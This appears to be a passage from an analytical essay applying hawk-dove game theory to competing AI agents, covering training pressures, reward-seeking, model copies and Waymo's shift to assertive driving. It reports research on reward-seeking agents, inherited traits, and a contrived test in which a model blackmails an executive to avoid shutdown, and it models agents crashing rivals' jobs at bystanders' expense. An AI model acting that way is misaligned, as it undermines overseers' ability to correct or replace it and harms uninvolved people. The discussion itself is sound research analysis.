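A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to occur in answers that score well for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In an artificial example with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave a trait no effect on the reward. The trait rose during training when they made it more common among good answers and fell when they made it more common among bad ones. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding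 only correctness. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Willingness to escalate might hitchhike in the same way if agents that push past obstacles finish more of their tasks, but these experiments did not involve contests.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more common. One prediction is that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as figuring out what the grader will reward. In a simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

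A fitness-seeking agent would escalate or hold back depending on which losses reduce its reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes agents that seek reward on the current training episode, agents that seek the return on their current action, and agents that seek influence after deployment. Damage discovered only after the episode would not deter the first two, but it would deter the third if it made developers less likely to deploy the model.

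It's far from certain that training produces such agents. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate Apollo Research and OpenAI's finding that reward-seeking grew during training, but the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* suggests that the behavior a model ends up with can depend on the strategies it starts with. If so, two models given the same rewards could settle into different behavior, as two populations can in the 1973 game.

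In a limited sense, models can also inherit traits from one another, because new models often learn partly by imitating the answers of an older "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined what they call hereditary traits in Google's Gemini. One was blackmail in a highly contrived test, which came largely from the teacher. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove the behavior, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did.

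### When others bear the damage

Suppose pairs of AI agents compete for blocks of computing time. Each block is worth V = 4 and has a registered holder. If both agents escalate, each tries to crash the other's jobs, and the loser's crash does damage of 10. The companies that run these agents keep the kinds that do well for them and drop the rest, so C is the part of the damage that the loser's own company bears.

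At first the loser's company pays for all the damage, so C = 10. An agent that attacks a holder gets −3 on average, while one that retreats gets 0, so retreating is better and a population that respects registration has no fights. Now suppose that crashes spread to other customers on the same servers, who have no say in which agents the companies use. The total damage is still 10, but the loser's company pays only 3 of it. Attacking a holder now yields (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 on average, which is better than retreating, so agents that attack holders spread until every contest is a fight.

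The table shows the steps in between and what happens if agents can't tell who holds a block and so play the ordinary hawk-dove game.

| Cost to the loser's company | Cost to other customers | Value of attacking a holder | Hawks if holders are not visible | Total damage per contest if holders are not visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −3 | 40% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2 | −2 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.5 | 80% | 6.4 |
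| 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 100% | 10 |

In the last row, each company still gains 0.5 per contest on average, while the other customers lose 7. Each contest therefore destroys 6 more than the prize is worth. Fighting increases gradually as the companies' share of the damage falls if holders are not visible, but if they are, nothing changes until C drops below 4, when respect for registration collapses. A long peaceful record would then be weak evidence of how close the agents were to fighting.

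Shifting damage onto bystanders pushes toward escalation by the definition of C, but how often this happens is less clear. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers, programs that download web pages, which accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites while competing to collect training data from them. The crawlers did not fight each other, but their competition still harmed bystanders.

Damage to an agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, is harder to judge. It counts against the agent in selection if the principal responds to a crash by switching to a different agent, but not if the principal can't tell which agent caused the crash.

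A model of companies racing to develop AI shows a similar shift. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the game, which comes from earlier work by Domingos and Han. In each round, two companies each choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and pays more immediately. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the company ahead at the end wins 100. It then loses everything with a probability equal to a fixed maximum times the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development. If the companies tie, they split the prize and both face this risk.

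Two companies that are always safe earn an average payoff of 59 each. Against an always-safe rival, a company that is always unsafe averages 109 if the maximum risk is 10%, but 12 if it is 90%. In Domingos and Han's evolutionary version, as Pham and colleagues reconstructed it, the most common strategy at 10% was to be unsafe in every round. At 60% it was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy the rival. In this game, only the company that takes a risk bears it. If most of the harm fell on the public, selection would favor the same behavior as at 10%.

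When Pham and colleagues had language models play the game, the models followed no common policy, and a model could recall the rules well but calculate expected payoffs poorly. Changing who bears the damage may therefore affect a population under selection more reliably than it affects agents that only read about the change in their instructions.

### Backups and copies

A backup can reduce what an agent loses in defeat. If, 70% of the time, a company restores a defeated agent exactly as it was and at no expense, C falls from 10 to 3, which is enough to turn restraint into escalation in the same example. Backups push toward escalation, but perhaps not very far, because they don't bring back lost money or a customer's trust, and a company may decide not to restore an agent that keeps losing.

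If a model runs in a million copies, losing one hardly affects its numbers, and neither does winning one prize. The value of winning (V) and the harm from losing a fight (C) shrink in proportion, so their ratio, which determines the share of Hawks, stays the same. Having many copies encourages escalation only if selection counts wins more fully than losses, for example because a company advertises its agents' successes and never hears about some of their failures.

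### Agents that face replacement

By Grafen's argument, an animal that will never breed again has nothing to lose by fighting. If a developer has already decided to replace an AI agent next week and will train no later model on its records, the agent's type also has nothing to lose, but it has nothing to gain from winning either. V and C are then both zero, so selection doesn't favor any particular behavior in the agent's last week.

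A developer that sets two models against each other and keeps only the winner creates a situation closer to that of the honeybee queens. The losing model has no future whether it fought or gave way, so C is zero and V is very large. Over many generations of models, this should select for escalation at almost any risk. If the developer also judged the models on how much damage they caused, giving way could be the better way to survive.

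An agent can also calculate that it has nothing to lose, even if it was never selected for desperate behavior. GPT-5.2 escalated further in Payne's games with deadlines than in those without. In the blackmail test that Engels and Nanda used, a model can threaten an executive to prevent its own shutdown. If later models learn from the agent's answers, though, the agent's behavior outlasts it. Replacing agents probably encourages escalation when their survival depends on the outcome of a contest. Otherwise, the effect depends mostly on what the agent has already learned.

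### Copies that meet each other

Contests between copies of one model should be more restrained because they resemble contests between close relatives, but this depends on how the model changes.

Suppose that each company updates all copies of its agent at once. Its market share then has the same effect as relatedness among animals that inherit a chance of escalating. If every company tries to maximize the average payoff of its own agents, four companies with equal market shares will end up with agents that escalate as often as half-siblings would. With two such companies, the agents will escalate as often as full siblings would.

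But companies may care more about outperforming their rivals. Extra escalation then also helps a company by lowering its rivals' payoffs. This benefit exactly offsets the harm that the company's copies do to each other, and the agents go back to escalating 40% of the time. Similarly, fig wasps gain little by sparing a brother that competes for the same females. A large market share therefore favors restraint only if the company judges its agents by their total results. It has no such effect if buyers choose by comparing one company's agents with another's.

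Training a model against itself doesn't automatically produce restraint either. The plain learners of Bouteiller and colleagues settled at V/C when they played themselves, since each adjusted as though its opponent were independent. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that instances of a fitness-seeking model generally share no common goal, because each may care only about the reward for its own current actions. One instance may therefore have no reason to spare another, even though they have the same weights. The analogy with relatives is probably the least dependable of these reasons to expect restraint.

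### Permissions, readable code and separate populations

Computer systems readily supply the visible differences that an ownership convention depends on, such as an account's registered owner or a reservation's recorded time. These differences favor restraint as long as an attacker's type would suffer a loss greater than V. A system can also block an agent that lacks permission, and peace then no longer depends on what the intruder stands to lose.

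Some resources have no owner. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service that many AI assistants share. The assistants are anonymous and cannot negotiate, and if too many use the service heavily, it slows down for everyone. No assistant has a better claim than the others, so a convention has no basis for deciding which of them should yield.

Even when ownership is clear, the owner may be the one that yields, as in the simulations by Foley and colleagues. That outcome may fit software better than animals, because a service that grants an unreasonable demand remains at the same address afterward.

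Readable code can encourage brinkmanship, because people can gain by deploying programs that visibly never retreat, but it can also encourage restraint, because developers can inspect strategies in advance. Willis and colleagues had language models describe their strategies in words and then write them as code, partly so that a developer could read, test and reject a dangerous one. Inspection helps only if the developer wants to reject such a strategy, and a user who would profit from an agent that visibly never yields might choose it for that reason.

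Most AI agents are not short programs, and nobody can read a commitment to fight from a large model's weights, so opponents would have to rely on records of past behavior. These records are weaker evidence, because a company can change its agent overnight, but an agent can still benefit from a record of aggression. If it is known to have won its last dispute, the next opponent may give way, as in Johnstone's model of eavesdroppers. Without experiments on hawk-dove itself, we can't say which effect of visibility is larger.

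The agents of two companies could also split, without anyone planning it, into a side that always insists and a side that always yields. This split favors restraint, but it lasts only if behavior spreads within each side and not between them. If the yielding company's customers can switch to the other company, the yielding agents disappear, and the remaining agents, which have learned to insist, then face each other in disputes.

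### Self-driving cars that stopped giving way

Human drivers and self-driving cars are two populations that can easily tell each other apart. Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, became known for their caution. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes a driver named Rojas who goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. In the two-population game, Waymos could have kept yielding to human drivers indefinitely.

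Instead, Waymo changed how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley (2025) that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive." SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), drawing on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle, described cars that began to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk. Six months later, Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* reported sharper lane changes, an illegal U-turn and a lane change without a signal.

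Waymo clearly selected against caution, but it is much less clear that it did so because people exploited the caution. Ludwick said that the company needed more assertive driving to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. His colleague David Margines told the Chronicle that assertive drivers are more predictable. It was Bindley, not the company, who compared the cars to a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him. Exploitation could still have contributed, since a car that everyone cuts off is slow, and according to SFist the company wanted passengers to arrive sooner.

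A car can drive assertively without playing Hawk. At a four-way stop, the driver who arrives first has priority, which works like ownership. A car that lets everyone else go first is a Dove. If it goes when its turn comes and otherwise waits, it is closer to Bourgeois, and other drivers can predict what it will do, as Margines said. Some of the reported rule-breaking, such as crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, isn't a contest. But Bindley also describes a Waymo that avoided waiting its turn at a four-way stop by setting off with the car beside it, which looks more like playing Hawk and relying on others to brake.

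Waymo escaped some of the penalties for breaking traffic rules. Police in San Bruno stopped the car that made the illegal U-turn, but California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. Bindley noted that this was about to change. But a serious crash could drive away passengers and bring in regulators. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the IIHS, an American road-safety institute, found a crash rate 68% lower over about 50 million driverless miles. That is half the distance Waymo had reported by December 2025, so much of it was probably driven in the earlier, more cautious style. We can't tell from either figure whether the change in style made the cars safer, as Waymo says it did.

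### Can designers favor restraint?

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favor AI agents that deceive, gain power and pursue their own interests. Natural selection requires only variation, some form of inheritance and differences in success, and AI systems can have all three. Designers choose what to build, but a company that holds its agents back may lose to one that does not. Waymo's decision is a mild example of this pressure, although the company said its goal was better driving.

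Selfish agents won't necessarily escalate, even if Hendrycks is right that selection favors them. Every animal in the hawk-dove game is selfish, and most contests end without injury when the cost of injury, C, is 10. His argument is most worrying where others bear the damage, or where agents become so strong that humans can no longer impose any cost on them.

The opposing view is that developers, unlike nature, can choose what to reward. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report in *Beneficial Trait RL* that this brought broad improvements on several tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. They reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including on subjects outside the training data.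 The effects were much weaker in other models, perhaps because the training examples were not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

Engels and Nanda found that filtering bad examples out of the training data often fails to remove a behavior, but that a good behavior is easier to pass on once a teacher model has it. So developers can probably instill restraint, and doing so may be easier than removing aggression later.

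Restraint might not last even if developers select for it, because users also select agents. In Willis and colleagues' simulated market, every model was available with a cooperative attitude, but users in large groups still mostly ended up with selfish ones. Developers and governments can respond by changing the payoffs as well as the agents. If a training reward counted harm to bystanders, or a law made companies pay for it, C in the computing example would rise from 3 back to 10, and attacking a holder would again be a losing strategy.

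*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, falls between these positions. It lists selection pressures among seven risk factors, which also include unequal information and difficulties with commitment and trust. It also treats conflict as a danger even when each agent faithfully serves its own user, because users want incompatible things. On this view, good design matters, but developers also have to test how agents behave together.

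In the hawk-dove game, an agent that always gives way would earn only half as much, among agents that respect ownership, as one that yields to owners but defends what its user already holds. Users who compared results would switch to the second agent, even though the first would look safe if a developer tested it alone. Restraint is therefore most likely to survive competition if it includes some willingness to resist.
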